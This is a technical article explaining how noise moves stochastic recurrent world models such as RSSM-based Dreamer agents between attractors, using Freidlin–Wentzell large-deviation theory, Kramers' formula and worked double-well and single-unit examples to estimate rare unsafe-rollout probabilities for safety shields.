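# Noise-induced transitions between attractors in stochastic recurrent world models

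## Recurrent world models, their attractors and their noise

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will develop, usually given the actions of an agent in it. A recurrent world model does this by repeatedly applying one learned map to its own last output, with fresh random numbers at every step. Iterated maps often settle into a pattern. A model of a walking robot might settle into predicting a steady gait, or a robot lying still on the floor, and the prediction will keep to either pattern for a long time. Occasionally, an unlikely run of random numbers moves it from one pattern to the other, which physicists call a noise-induced transition. If the second pattern is unsafe, the rate of these transitions determines how often the model predicts an accident.

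Researchers apply the term "world model" to many kinds of system. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) limits it to models with an internal state that summarises more than the current observation, changes in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the agent's actions. A rollout is one trajectory sampled from such a model without new observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) counts the fact that rollouts need no contact with the real environment among their main advantages, since real trials with robots and cars can be slow, costly or unsafe.

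### What rollouts are for

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent that plans with rollouts. At every time step, PlaNet samples a batch of candidate action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, shifts its sampling distribution toward the highest-scoring sequences and repeats. Hafner and colleagues found one rollout per candidate sufficient and used the computing time to evaluate more candidates. This is sensible for average rewards but risky for rare events such as jumps between attractors, because a single rollout will almost never contain the jump, and when it does, the score doesn't show whether the action sequence was good or the sample was lucky.

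The Dreamer agents that followed use rollouts as training data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. In DreamerV3, the network that chooses actions learns from trajectories that the world model generates, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

Rollouts can also be used to check safety before the agent acts. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds such a check, called a shield, to a DreamerV3 agent playing Atari games. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 rollouts of 15 steps each and uses a learned estimate of later violations to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. If fewer than 99% of the rollouts stay safe, a backup policy takes over. Over 10 million interactions, the shield cut violations from 427,476 to 10,936 in KungFuMaster,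 but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in the driving game Enduro. These results come from one training run per game.

With 512 samples, the shield triggers the backup only if at least six rollouts are unsafe. If the true chance of an accident within the look-ahead is one in a thousand, about 60% of the checks will contain no unsafe rollout, and hardly any will contain six. The shield is working as intended, since it is designed to tolerate a 10% risk, but an agent that runs for 100,000 steps with a one-in-a-thousand risk per look-ahead should expect about three accidents.

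### The recurrent state-space model

Most of this work uses one architecture, the recurrent state-space model or RSSM, which Hafner and colleagues introduced with PlaNet. Its state has two parts. The recurrent part $h_t$ is a vector of network activations that follows deterministically from the previous step; the random part $z_t$ is a fresh draw from a distribution that depends on $h_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t).$$

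Here $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $f$ is a recurrent neural network. Hafner and colleagues argued in 2018 that planning needs both parts, because a purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures and a purely random one has trouble carrying information across many steps. In PlaNet, $z_t$ is Gaussian. Later versions, starting with the one in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), use a vector of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed number of values.

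While images arrive, an encoder uses each new image $x_t$ to supply a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ that is better informed than $p$. The model draws $z_t$ from $q$, so each image pulls the state back toward what is really happening. Training penalises the divergence between $p$ and $q$ so that $p$ can replace $q$ when the observations stop. The model then runs on its own samples, and nothing corrects it. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls such runs prior rollouts and contrasts them with rollouts in which every prediction reaches only one step beyond a state that the encoder has just updated. The DreamerV3 paper shows long predictions of 45 frames, made from five starting images without further correction.

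### Attractors, basins and metastability

Fix the policy, so that the action depends only on the model's state and perhaps some randomness of its own. Actions then drop out as a separate input. Write $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ for the whole state and $\xi_t$ for all the random numbers of step $t$, and the rollout becomes a random map, $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, \xi_{t+1})$. (If the actions come from a list written in advance, as in PlaNet's planner, the map changes from step to step and the definitions below need more care.)

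To get a noiseless version, replace every draw by a typical value. For a Gaussian $z_t$ the natural choice is its mean $\mu(h_t)$, and with a deterministic policy $\pi$ this leaves a map on $h$ alone:

$$h_{t+1} = G(h_t) = f\big(h_t,\ \mu(h_t),\ \pi(h_t, \mu(h_t))\big).$$

For categorical variables, the mode (the most likely value) can serve the same purpose, but it switches abruptly as $h$ changes, so $G$ can be discontinuous.

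An attractor is a set of states, such as a fixed point or a cycle, to which the noiseless dynamics return after small disturbances. Its basin is the set of states from which they lead to it, and the basin boundary is the surface that separates two basins. For example, a rocker switch has two attractors, on and off. It springs back if pressed lightly but snaps to the other position if pressed past the middle. If the switch is bolted to a vibrating machine, it may stay on for weeks, trembling slightly, and then flip in a fraction of a second. Metastability is this pattern of staying near one attractor for much longer than the relaxation time (the time a small disturbance takes to die away) and then leaving it abruptly.

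The map $G$ can have more than one attractor. A fixed point is a solution of $h^* = G(h^*)$. By the standard test, given in the glossary of *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), it is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of $G$ at that point has modulus below one. A linear map with an attracting fixed point has no other fixed points, and every starting state leads to it. Neural networks are nonlinear, and even a single unit that feeds its output back to itself through a steep enough S-shaped curve has three fixed points. The outer two are stable, and the unstable middle one is the boundary between their basins. Attraction requires the map to shrink volumes somewhere. *LeHami* (2026) proposes a world model whose map preserves volume, and includes a short proof that such a map has no attracting fixed point, because iteration would have to squeeze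 a whole ball of states into an arbitrarily small one while keeping its volume. The map of an ordinary RSSM does not have to preserve volume.

*What should we forget?* (2025) simulates a recurrent network of 500 units that stores six patterns of activity as attractors, so that a state close to one pattern moves onto it. Independent noise in each unit would not move the network between patterns, because the fluctuations average out across units and the barrier between basins grows with the size of the network. Producing transitions required adding shared noise that pushed many units in the same direction at once. An RSSM has something similar built in, since a single draw of $z_t$ passes through $f$ and can move every component of $h$ together.

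An attractor can be a cycle as well as a point. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) looks for cycles in a trained recurrent agent that moves through mazes. Because a loop in the data does not show that the loop attracts, the study also perturbed the state slightly and measured whether the difference grew or shrank. The growth rates, known as Lyapunov exponents, peaked near −0.004 for the trained network and near +0.028 for one with random weights. A negative exponent indicates attraction, though −0.004 is barely below zero.

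### The question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists studied how noise moves recurrent networks between attractors well before RSSMs existed. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reviews the field, which grew partly out of the Amari–Hopfield network. This model of associative memory stores memories as low-energy states and has the same mathematics as a magnet made of many small "spins". Thermal noise occasionally flips a finite magnet of this kind between opposite magnetisations.

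The other source of this idea is neural recordings. Groups of cortical neurons hold one pattern of firing rates for roughly 0.3 to 3 seconds, then switch quickly to another. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) gives an example from nine neurons in the taste cortex of a rat. It also describes rats that had to wait for a reward. Patterns in their motor cortex came just before their actions, and the times spent in each pattern had a skewed distribution. The timing of animal movements typically varies with an exponential tail, which a constant chance of leaving a pattern per unit of time would produce. In the model Mazzucato favours, noise that enters the cortex along a few shared directions causes the transitions.

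Brinkman and colleagues point out that large deterministic networks with random connections, grouped into strongly linked clusters, jump between patterns at seemingly random times, so irregular switching does not prove that noise is the cause. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a living brain, but in a world model one can set the noise to zero and check whether the switching continues.

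### The probability of an unsafe rollout

Let $U$ be a set of model states that count as unsafe. Defining it is already a problem, because an encoder may discard the detail that matters, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) stresses that a safe and an unsafe situation can then share one internal state. Given $U$, the quantity of interest for a rollout of $T$ steps that starts at $s_0$ is

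$$P_T(s_0) = \Pr\big(s_t \in U \ \text{for some}\ 1 \le t \le T \,\big|\, s_0\big).$$

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield estimates one minus this number by counting.

When escape is rare there is a shortcut. Suppose the rollout starts near a safe attractor and $U$ is the other basin. After a relaxation time or so, the state has spread over the neighbourhood of the attractor and lost any trace of where it began. From then on each step carries the same small probability $k$ of leaving for good, which is the escape rate. The chance of still being in the basin after $T$ steps is $(1-k)^T$, close to $e^{-kT}$, and the mean escape time is $\tau = 1/k$. So

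$$P_T \approx 1 - e^{-T/\tau} \approx \frac{T}{\tau} \qquad \text{when } T \ll \tau.$$

If the mean escape time is 10,000 steps, a 1,000-step rollout has a 9.5% chance of jumping, close to the 10% given by dividing rollout length by mean escape time. For a 16-step rollout, like those DreamerV3 trains on, the same ratio gives 0.16%, but that figure may be unreliable. A jump takes several steps to build up, so the ratio overstates the risk if the rollout starts at the attractor and ends before the state has had time to spread. It can badly understate the risk if the rollout starts near the boundary.

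The條件 "for good" matters because a noisy state that has just crossed the boundary may well cross back on the next step. Anyone counting escapes should therefore wait until the trajectory comes near the other attractor. If the unsafe set begins at the boundary itself, even a brief crossing counts, and the relevant rate is that of first crossings, not lasting ones.

*Data-driven analysis of metastability in a stochastic bistable system* (2026) recalls from the general theory that the mean exit time $\tau$ grows exponentially as noise weakens, at a rate set by the height of a barrier. The theory measures this height with a function called the quasipotential. Because the growth is exponential, $\tau$ quickly becomes very large and is very sensitive to mistakes.

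### Three ways for a predicted jump to be wrong or right

Some of the noise in a world model is appropriate because real environments are unpredictable. For example, a model may be correct to give a car on ice a small chance of spinning. Berger and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data or imperfect learning. Studying rare jumps requires a finer division, because imperfect learning can introduce errors into either the noise or the deterministic part of the model, with different results.

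In the weak-noise regime, the logarithm of the mean escape time $\tau$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one step. If that logarithm is 10, the mean escape time is about 22,000 steps. In a model that has learned a $\sigma$ 10% too large, it would be near 3,900 steps, yet an error of this size would hardly show in one-step predictions. Designers sometimes add noise on purpose. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into DreamerV3's categorical variables to keep training stable, so these variables can never become deterministic, however predictable the environment.

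Errors in the deterministic part can move the basin boundary or create or destroy attractors. A small change in $f$ may make a stable fixed point merge with the unstable one on its basin boundary, so that both vanish and the model drifts slowly through a region where the real system would stay. The model can also have an attractor that the real system lacks. Berger and colleagues report qualitative signs that RSSM rollouts are drawn to familiar regions whether or not the real environment goes there.

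*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives a clear example of a world model with wrong dynamics. Cao and Bansal trained a DreamerV3-style model of a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Safety filters built on the model let the car hit the obstacle. One filter relied on an ensemble of networks whose disagreement should show where the model is unreliable, but the networks agreed almost everywhere, including in the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal's remedy compares each predicted state with the one the encoder infers from the next image, and makes the filter more cautious as the gap widens. This requires a steady supply of new images. A rollout has none, so the remedy cannot flag a wrongly predicted jump while the rollout is still running.

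Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a model can estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within a margin $e$ if its one-step distribution differs from the true one by at most $e/n$ in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Detecting a jump that has probability $T/\tau$ over $T$ steps requires a margin smaller than $T/\tau$, and so, under this condition, a one-step error below $1/\tau$. For a mean escape time of 10,000 steps, the error must be below one part in ten thousand at every state, which is a demanding requirement for a network trained on images. The condition is stricter than necessary, and Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that accuracy on the safety-relevant states may be enough. For rare jumps, those are mostly the states along the most likely path out of the basin.

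## A particle in a double well: the theory of rare escapes

The most likely path out of a basin has an exact definition. It comes from a theory that two mathematicians, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, began to publish in the late 1960s. Its standard example is much simpler than a neural network: a particle with a few resting places, which random kicks keep shaking. In continuous time the particle moves according to

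$$dX = b(X)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,dW .$$

The drift $b(X)$ is the velocity the particle would have without noise. $W$ is Brownian motion. Its change over a time $\Delta t$ is a Gaussian random vector with variance $\Delta t$ in each direction, so the noise has variance $\varepsilon$ per unit of time. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the particle follows the drift to an attractor and stays there. The same reasoning applies to a rollout, although the numerical results differ because a rollout moves in steps instead of continuously.

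### The cost of a path

Suppose the particle is to follow a particular path $\varphi(t)$, which need not go where the drift leads. In a short time $\Delta t$ the path moves by $\varphi'\Delta t$. The drift supplies $b(\varphi)\Delta t$ of this, and the noise has to supply the rest. A Gaussian kick with variance $\varepsilon\Delta t$ has the required size with a probability density proportional to

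$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\varphi' - b(\varphi)|^2\,\Delta t}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

Kicks at different times are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. For a whole path of duration $T$ the product is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{S_T[\varphi]}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad S_T[\varphi] = \frac12\int_0^T |\varphi'(t) - b(\varphi(t))|^2\,dt .$$

*Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) starts from this calculation and treats everything else as an extension of it. The action of a path, $S_T$, is zero if the path follows the drift and otherwise grows with the square of the push the noise must provide.

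The action does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so weaker noise does not change the ranking of the paths but increases the ratios between their probabilities. If two paths have actions of 0.5 and 0.6, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

A random path never exactly follows a curve chosen in advance, so the theory considers the probability that the particle stays in a thin tube around $\varphi$. This probability is roughly $e^{-S/\varepsilon}$, in the sense that $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of this probability tends to $-S$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For a large set of paths, such as all those that leave a basin within 100 units of time, the same limit holds with $S$ replaced by the lowest action in the set, provided the set is reasonably well behaved. This is the Freidlin–Wentzell large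 deviation principle. It implies that when the noise is weak and a rare event does occur, the particle almost certainly follows a path close to one with the lowest action. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the case without drift to Schilder in 1966 and the general one to Wentzell and Freidlin.

The quasipotential is the least action that takes the particle from an attractor $x^*$ to a given state $x$, however long the journey lasts:

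$$V(x) = \inf_{T>0}\ \inf_{\varphi(0)=x^*,\ \varphi(T)=x} S_T[\varphi].$$

A path that attains this value is a minimum-action path. Yan works through the example of a spring, with drift $b(x) = -x$ and an attractor at 0. With the noise written as above, the least action needed to go from 0 to $x$ in time $T$ is $x^2/(1-e^{-2T})$. This approaches its minimum, $V(x) = x^2$, only as $T$ goes to infinity, but it is 16% above the minimum for $T=1$ and only 0.25% above it for $T=3$. The drift is weak near the attractor, so leaving slowly takes the least action.

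### How long an escape takes

The exit-time theorem turns the quasipotential into a waiting time. Aleksian and Villeneuve (2025), in *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications*, list the usual assumptions. A bounded region contains a single attractor, the noiseless dynamics lead there from everywhere in the region, the drift on the region's edge points strictly inward, and the noise can push in every direction. Let $\tau$ be the random time at which the particle first leaves, and $\Delta V$ the lowest value of $V$ on the edge. Then

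$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\ \varepsilon\log \mathbb{E}[\tau] = \Delta V ,$$

or loosely, the mean exit time grows like $e^{\Delta V/\varepsilon}$.

Berglund's sketch of the proof explains why by dividing time into long intervals of equal length. In each interval, the particle escapes with a probability of roughly $e^{-\Delta V/\varepsilon}$. If it doesn't escape, it soon returns to near the attractor and starts again, so the mean number of attempts is about $e^{\Delta V/\varepsilon}$. The starting point makes no difference in the limit.

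Repeated independent attempts also produce an exponential distribution of exit times. Martin Day proved in 1983 that the probability of waiting longer than $s$ times the mean tends to $e^{-s}$. About 37% of waits exceed the mean, and almost 10% are shorter than a tenth of it. The exponential distribution justifies treating the escape rate as a constant.

The theorem also predicts where the particle exits. As the noise weakens, the particle becomes almost certain to leave near the boundary point that takes the least forcing from the noise to reach. Almada (2014), in *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem*, notes that if several points tie for the least forcing, the theorem does not give the probability of exit near each one, and each case needs its own analysis.

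A full basin does not quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because the drift on its boundary runs along the boundary rather than inward. This drift often leads toward a saddle, a resting point that attracts in some directions and repels in at least one. Berglund therefore applies the theorem to a slightly smaller region whose edge passes close to the saddle. Getting from there to the next attractor takes negligible time in the limit.

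Aleksian and Villeneuve prove that small errors in the drift and noise coefficients change the exponent only slightly. For any tolerance $\eta$ there is a margin $\kappa$ such that, if a second process has drift and noise coefficients within $\kappa$ of the first everywhere and at all times, the exponent of its mean exit time is within $\eta$ of $\Delta V$. This is encouraging for learned models, but only up to a point, because Aleksian and Villeneuve give no formula for $\kappa$ and the error in the exponent is still divided by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the escape time to be wrong by a factor of about 150.

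### Kramers' formula and a worked example

In one dimension every drift is the downhill slope of some potential, $b = -U'$, where $U$ now denotes a height rather than an unsafe set. The particle moves downhill without momentum, like a bead sliding through thick syrup. A double well has two valleys with a hill between them.

For such a drift the action is easy to minimise. Expanding the square gives

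$$\frac12\int_0^T(\varphi'+U'(\varphi))^2dt = \frac12\int_0^T(\varphi'-U'(\varphi))^2dt + 2\big[U(\varphi(T))-U(\varphi(0))\big].$$

The last term depends only on the endpoints. The integral on the right cannot be negative, and it is zero when $\varphi' = +U'$, meaning the particle climbs the hill at the same speed as it would slide down. So the most likely path up is the path down in reverse, and the barrier $\Delta V$ is twice the height difference $\Delta U$ between the top of the hill and the bottom of the valley.

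This factor of two often causes mistakes. Berglund and many others write the noise as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW$, which absorbs the factor, while Almada writes $\varepsilon\,dW$, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2$ in every exponent. Copying an exponent from one convention into another can give the square or the square root of the correct exponential.

The exit-time theorem leaves out the prefactor, the number that multiplies the exponential. The physicist Hendrik Kramers supplied it in 1940. For a valley bottom $x^*$ and a hilltop $z^*$, the mean time to reach the other valley is

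$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(x^*)\,|U''(z^*)|}}\ e^{2\Delta U/\varepsilon}.$$

The second derivatives measure curvature. Small curvatures lengthen the wait, because the particle spends much of its time far from the hill in a wide, flat valley, and on a flat hilltop it moves back and forth and often returns to the valley it came from. In more dimensions, the formula contains determinants of the matrices of second derivatives, and a wider pass shortens the wait. Berglund dates the first complete proof of the multidimensional formula to 2004.

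Take $U(x) = x^4/4 - x^2/2$. The valleys are at $-1$ and $+1$ and the hilltop is at 0, with $\Delta U = 1/4$ and $\Delta V = 1/2$. The curvature is 2 in the valleys and $-1$ at the top, which makes the prefactor $2\pi/\sqrt2 \approx 4.44$. In one dimension the mean time from $-1$ to $+1$ also has an exact expression as a double integral,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\int_{-1}^{1}\int_{-\infty}^{z} e^{2[U(z)-U(y)]/\varepsilon}\,dy\,dz ,$$

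so Kramers' approximation can be compared with the true value.

| | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level $\sigma = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.316 | 0.224 |
| Exponential alone, $e^{\Delta V/\varepsilon}$ | 148 | 22,026 |
| Kramers' formula | 659 | 97,900 |
| Exact mean time | 730 | 102,000 |
| $\varepsilon \log \mathbb{E}[\tau]$, exact | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Lowering $\sigma$ by 29% makes the escape 140 times slower. Within 100 units of time, the particle has about a 13% chance of reaching the other valley at the higher noise level and about a 0.1% chance at the lower one. Kramers' formula is 10% too low in the first case and 4% too low in the second, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

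Errors in the potential have a similar effect. If a learned model's barrier were 10% too high, its mean escape time would be too long by a factor of about 1.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A model therefore has to reproduce the barrier height more accurately when escapes are rarer.

### Drifts that do not run downhill

With two or more state variables, most drifts are not the slope of any potential, and there is no reason to expect the drift of a trained network to be one. The quasipotential still exists. Where it is smooth, it splits the drift into two perpendicular parts,

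$$b = -\tfrac12\nabla V + \ell, \qquad \ell\cdot\nabla V = 0 ,$$

of which the first runs down the quasipotential and the second, $\ell$, circulates at constant height. A particle relaxing to the attractor follows $-\frac12\nabla V + \ell$. The minimum-action path out follows $+\frac12\nabla V + \ell$. Only the downhill part changes sign.

When a marble is dropped into a bowl of water that swirls clockwise, it spirals clockwise to the bottom. If random kicks ever lift it to the rim, it most likely spirals clockwise on the way out too, whereas its descent in reverse would be anticlockwise. So one cannot find the escape route by letting the model relax and reversing the trajectory.

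Yan illustrates this with a variant of a two-dimensional model by Maier and Stein:

$$b_1 = x_1 - x_1^3 - (\beta+1)x_1x_2^2, \qquad b_2 = -(1+x_1^2)x_2 .$$

Along the $x_1$-axis, this model is the double well of the worked example for every value of $\beta$. The resting points stay fixed, and the straight path over the hill always has an action of 1/2. The drift is a gradient for $\beta = 0$. It is no longer a gradient for $\beta$ between 0 and 3, but the straight path still has the least action. Beyond 3, the path of least action leaves the axis on the way up, returns to it at the saddle and then follows it down, and the barrier is lower than 1/2. Someone who located all the resting points and calculated only the action of the straight path between them would then overestimate the escape time exponentially, and could not detect the error from the resting points.

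For most drifts, then, $V$ has to come from a computer. One approach uses the fact that the last short step of a minimum-action path must itself be optimal. Written as an equation, this condition is

$$b\cdot\nabla V + \tfrac12|\nabla V|^2 = 0 ,$$

the stationary Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It has unwanted solutions. For the spring, $V = x^2$ satisfies it, but so does $V = 0$. The ordered upwind method avoids the problem by starting at the attractor and working outward across a grid, always fixing the lowest undecided value next. It finds the global minimum up to the accuracy of the grid. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Yan considers the method practical in two or three dimensions. The state of an RSSM usually has hundreds.

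Minimum-action methods give up the map of $V$ and look for a single path. They start from a guessed curve between two states and deform it until the action stops falling. Because the ideal path takes infinitely long, the geometric version eliminates time and minimises

$$\int_0^1 \big(|\varphi'|\,|b(\varphi)| - \varphi'\cdot b(\varphi)\big)\,ds$$

over the shape of the curve alone. The cost of one iteration grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so the method can handle large systems. What it finds may be only a local minimum, and a cheaper route elsewhere would mean that the true escape rate is higher.

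A third option is to learn the decomposition from data. In *Sparse identification of quasipotentials via a combined data-driven method*, Lin and Belardinelli (2026) train one neural network for the downhill part and another for the circulation. The training penalises errors in the predicted motion and any departure from a right angle between the two parts. A regression then fits a short formula to the networks. They apply the method to a model with a known quasipotential, a nanomechanical resonator and a four-dimensional system. They restrict the regression to states below a chosen height, because data far from the attractors are scarce and the fit there is unreliable. This is a problem for a physical system, since the barrier may lie among the states it seldom visits, but with a world model one can start as many rollouts there as needed.

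An RSSM also breaks the assumption that noise pushes in every direction, because its recurrent part follows deterministically from the previous step. Yan handles this case by giving each velocity a penalty set by the smallest noise that could produce it, or an infinite penalty if no noise could. The particle may still reach states that the noise cannot push it to directly, because the drift can carry it there after a kick in another direction. The action remains well defined, but formulas that divide by the noise strength in each direction no longer work without modification.

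The prefactor changes too. Bouchet and Reygner (2015), in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes*, derive a version of Kramers' formula in which the quasipotential replaces the potential and there is an additional factor, the exponential of an integral along the minimum-action path. The integrand measures how far the long-run distribution departs from the simple form it has for a gradient drift. Their derivation assumes that $V$ is smooth near the path, which they expect to be the typical case. *Dirichlet's and Thomson's principles for non-selfadjoint elliptic operators* (2017) and *Non-reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure I* (2020) contain rigorous proofs for special classes of drift. In January 2025, Aleksian and Villeneuve still described a proof under the general Freidlin–Wentzell assumptions as an open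 problem.

### Three or more attractors

A model of a walking robot could have separate attractors for a steady gait, a limp and a fall. Between jumps, the state loses all trace of its history except which basin it is in. On long time scales the dynamics therefore reduce to a Markov chain, a process that jumps between attractors with fixed probabilities. The probability of jumping from attractor $i$ to attractor $j$ is roughly $e^{-V_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, where $V_{ij}$ is the least action needed to get from $i$ to $j$.

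In the long run, a system with two attractors spends most of its time near the one that is harder to leave. This is not always the one that recovers faster from a small disturbance. The eigenvalues at a fixed point show whether it is stable, but they do not determine how long the state will stay near it. Yan simulates a model of plankton and their food in which disturbances die away almost twice as fast near one attractor, but the system spends 64% of its time near the other. Yan points out that the noise in this simulation is too strong for the theory to apply exactly.

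With three attractors, the time the system spends at each depends on how hard it is to reach as well as how hard it is to leave. Suppose that the minimum action is 1 from A to B and 4 from A to C, 2 from B to A and 4 from B to C, and 3 from C to either. C is the hardest to leave, but also the hardest to reach. Freidlin and Wentzell rank the attractors using directed trees. A tree for B has one arrow out of every other attractor, and following the arrows always leads to B. The tree's total is the sum of the minimum actions for its arrows. The smallest total is 4 for B (A→B, C→B), 5 for A (B→A, C→A) and 5 for C (A→B, B→C). The system spends nearly all its time at the attractor with the smallest total, which is B. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A and C each get a share of the time of very roughly $e^{-10}$, or one part in 22,000.

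The trees come from an exact formula for Markov chains, the matrix tree theorem. *Freidlin-Wentzell Solutions of Discrete Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Aleandri, Gabrielli and Pallotta, 2025) studies chains whose jump rates are exponentially small. In the limit, the equation that balances the probability flowing into and out of each state becomes a discrete Hamilton–Jacobi equation. This equation can have many solutions even though every chain has exactly one long-run distribution, and the trees determine the correct one. A method that only checks whether a candidate $V$ satisfies the equation can therefore accept a wrong ranking of the attractors.

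Long-run shares describe a system that has jumped many times. A rollout is usually far too short for that, so its behavior depends on where it starts and how high the barriers to its first few jumps are. If C is the fall, a rollout that starts at A will move to B and back many times before it reaches C, because the barriers between A and B are much lower than the barrier to C. We can therefore calculate the time to a fall by treating A and B as a single basin with a barrier of 4. Berglund mentions the general version, in which attractors form a hierarchy of such groups.

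### Crossing the boundary and coming back

When the particle reaches the top of the hill at $x = 0$, it is equally likely, by symmetry, to reach either valley first. Half the time, it therefore returns to the valley it started in. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the particle takes about 360 units of time on average to first reach the top, compared with about 730 to reach the other valley.

In two dimensions the difference can be larger. Zonca and Holcman (2020), in *Escape from an attractor generated by recurrent exit*, simulated a system with one attractor and one saddle. After each crossing of the basin boundary, 88% of trajectories came back inside, so a trajectory made about eight round trips before it left for good. The first crossing took 5.1 seconds on average and each round trip about one second, so the full escape took 2.6 times as long as the first crossing. In a simplified model of bursting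 in networks of neurons, the factor was 2.2.

Zonca and Holcman attribute the returns to very weak drift near the boundary. After a trajectory first crosses, noise keeps carrying it back and forth until it enters a cone-shaped region where the drift takes it away. The number of round trips did not change with the noise level over the range they tested. However, escapes in these simulations were not very rare. If the round trips stay equally short as the noise weakens, they will add a few seconds to a wait that grows exponentially, and the ratio of 2.6 should shrink.

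### What the limit leaves open

The exit-time theorem gives an exponent in the limit of vanishing noise, but convergence to that limit can be slow. The theorem's value is 0.5, while the exact values in the last row of the table are 0.66 and 0.58. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the value is still about 0.515, although the mean escape time is already around $2\times10^{22}$ units.

The exponential $e^{\Delta V/\varepsilon}$ is also not a bound on the escape time at any particular noise level, because it is a pure number, while the numerical value of the escape time depends on the unit of time. In the worked example, the exponential is 148, which is conservative because it is too low by a factor of about five. Measuring time in units ten times as long makes the drift and the noise variance ten times larger, so $\Delta V/\varepsilon$ stays at 5 and the exponential stays at 148. The mean escape time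 becomes 73, so the exponential is now too optimistic by a factor of two, although the particle has not changed. A guarantee at fixed noise requires a different kind of argument, such as a stochastic barrier function, which directly bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe set.

Even the predicted route can be wrong at realistic noise levels, because many paths with slightly higher action can together be more likely than the single minimum-action path. Yan cites the onset of turbulence in a fluid between two sliding plates, where the observed rare transitions do not follow the minimum-action path. If this happens in a world model, a search for that path will find a real escape route that few of the model's rollouts take.

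## A single noisy recurrent unit: escape in discrete time

A recurrent world model applies its map once per step and receives all of that step's noise at once. The differential equation of the double well spreads its noise evenly over time, so its formulas don't carry over unchanged. Suppose the state follows

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + \sigma\xi_t ,$$

where the $\xi_t$ are independent standard Gaussian draws. To follow a path $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$, the state needs a kick of $x_{t+1}-f(x_t)$ at step $t$. As in continuous time, the path's probability density is proportional to $e^{-S/\sigma^2}$, now with the discrete action

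$$S = \frac12\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big(x_{t+1}-f(x_t)\big)^2 .$$

The barrier $\Delta V$ is again the least action among all paths from the attractor to the basin boundary, with any number of steps allowed.

Kifer (1990), in *A Discrete-Time Version of the Wentzell-Friedlin Theory*, extended the theory of rare escapes to such chains. This version also covers noise added to a system that is already random, which would suit a rollout with a stochastic policy. Morrow and Sawyer (1989), in *Large Deviation Results for a Class of Markov Chains*, studied chains that move by $\beta h(x)$ per step on average, with a noise variance of order $1/N$. The time to leave a region around a stable fixed point grows like $e^{VN\beta}$, where $V$ solves a least-action problem. Their main application is gene frequencies in a finite population.

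Morrow and Sawyer's theorem also indicates when a differential equation is an adequate approximation. If $\beta$ shrinks toward zero and the state has one dimension, $V$ becomes the integral of drift over noise variance that gives the barrier in continuous time. This simplification is not available when $\beta$ stays at one. A recurrent network can move a long way in one step, and the following example shows how much this matters.

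### A unit that can be solved by hand

Take one recurrent unit with weight $w > 1$:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(w x_t, -1, 1) + \sigma\xi_t .$$

The clip function leaves numbers between $-1$ and $1$ unchanged and replaces any other number with the nearer limit. Without noise, a small positive state grows by a factor of $w$ per step until it reaches $+1$, and a small negative state ends at $-1$. The points $+1$ and $-1$ are the two attractors, and the unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary between their basins.

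The flat part of the clip function makes the example solvable. Any state above $1/w$ has a noiseless successor of exactly 1, so the next state does not depend on how far above $1/w$ the current one is. With $w=1.5$ the flat part begins at 0.667, so a downward kick from 1 that is smaller than 0.333 has no effect on the next state. With $\sigma = 0.15$, a draw from the attractor falls below 0.667 only 1.3% of the time.

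To find the cheapest way out, set the derivative of $S$ with respect to each intermediate state to zero:

$$x_t - f(x_{t-1}) = f'(x_t)\,\big[x_{t+1}-f(x_t)\big].$$

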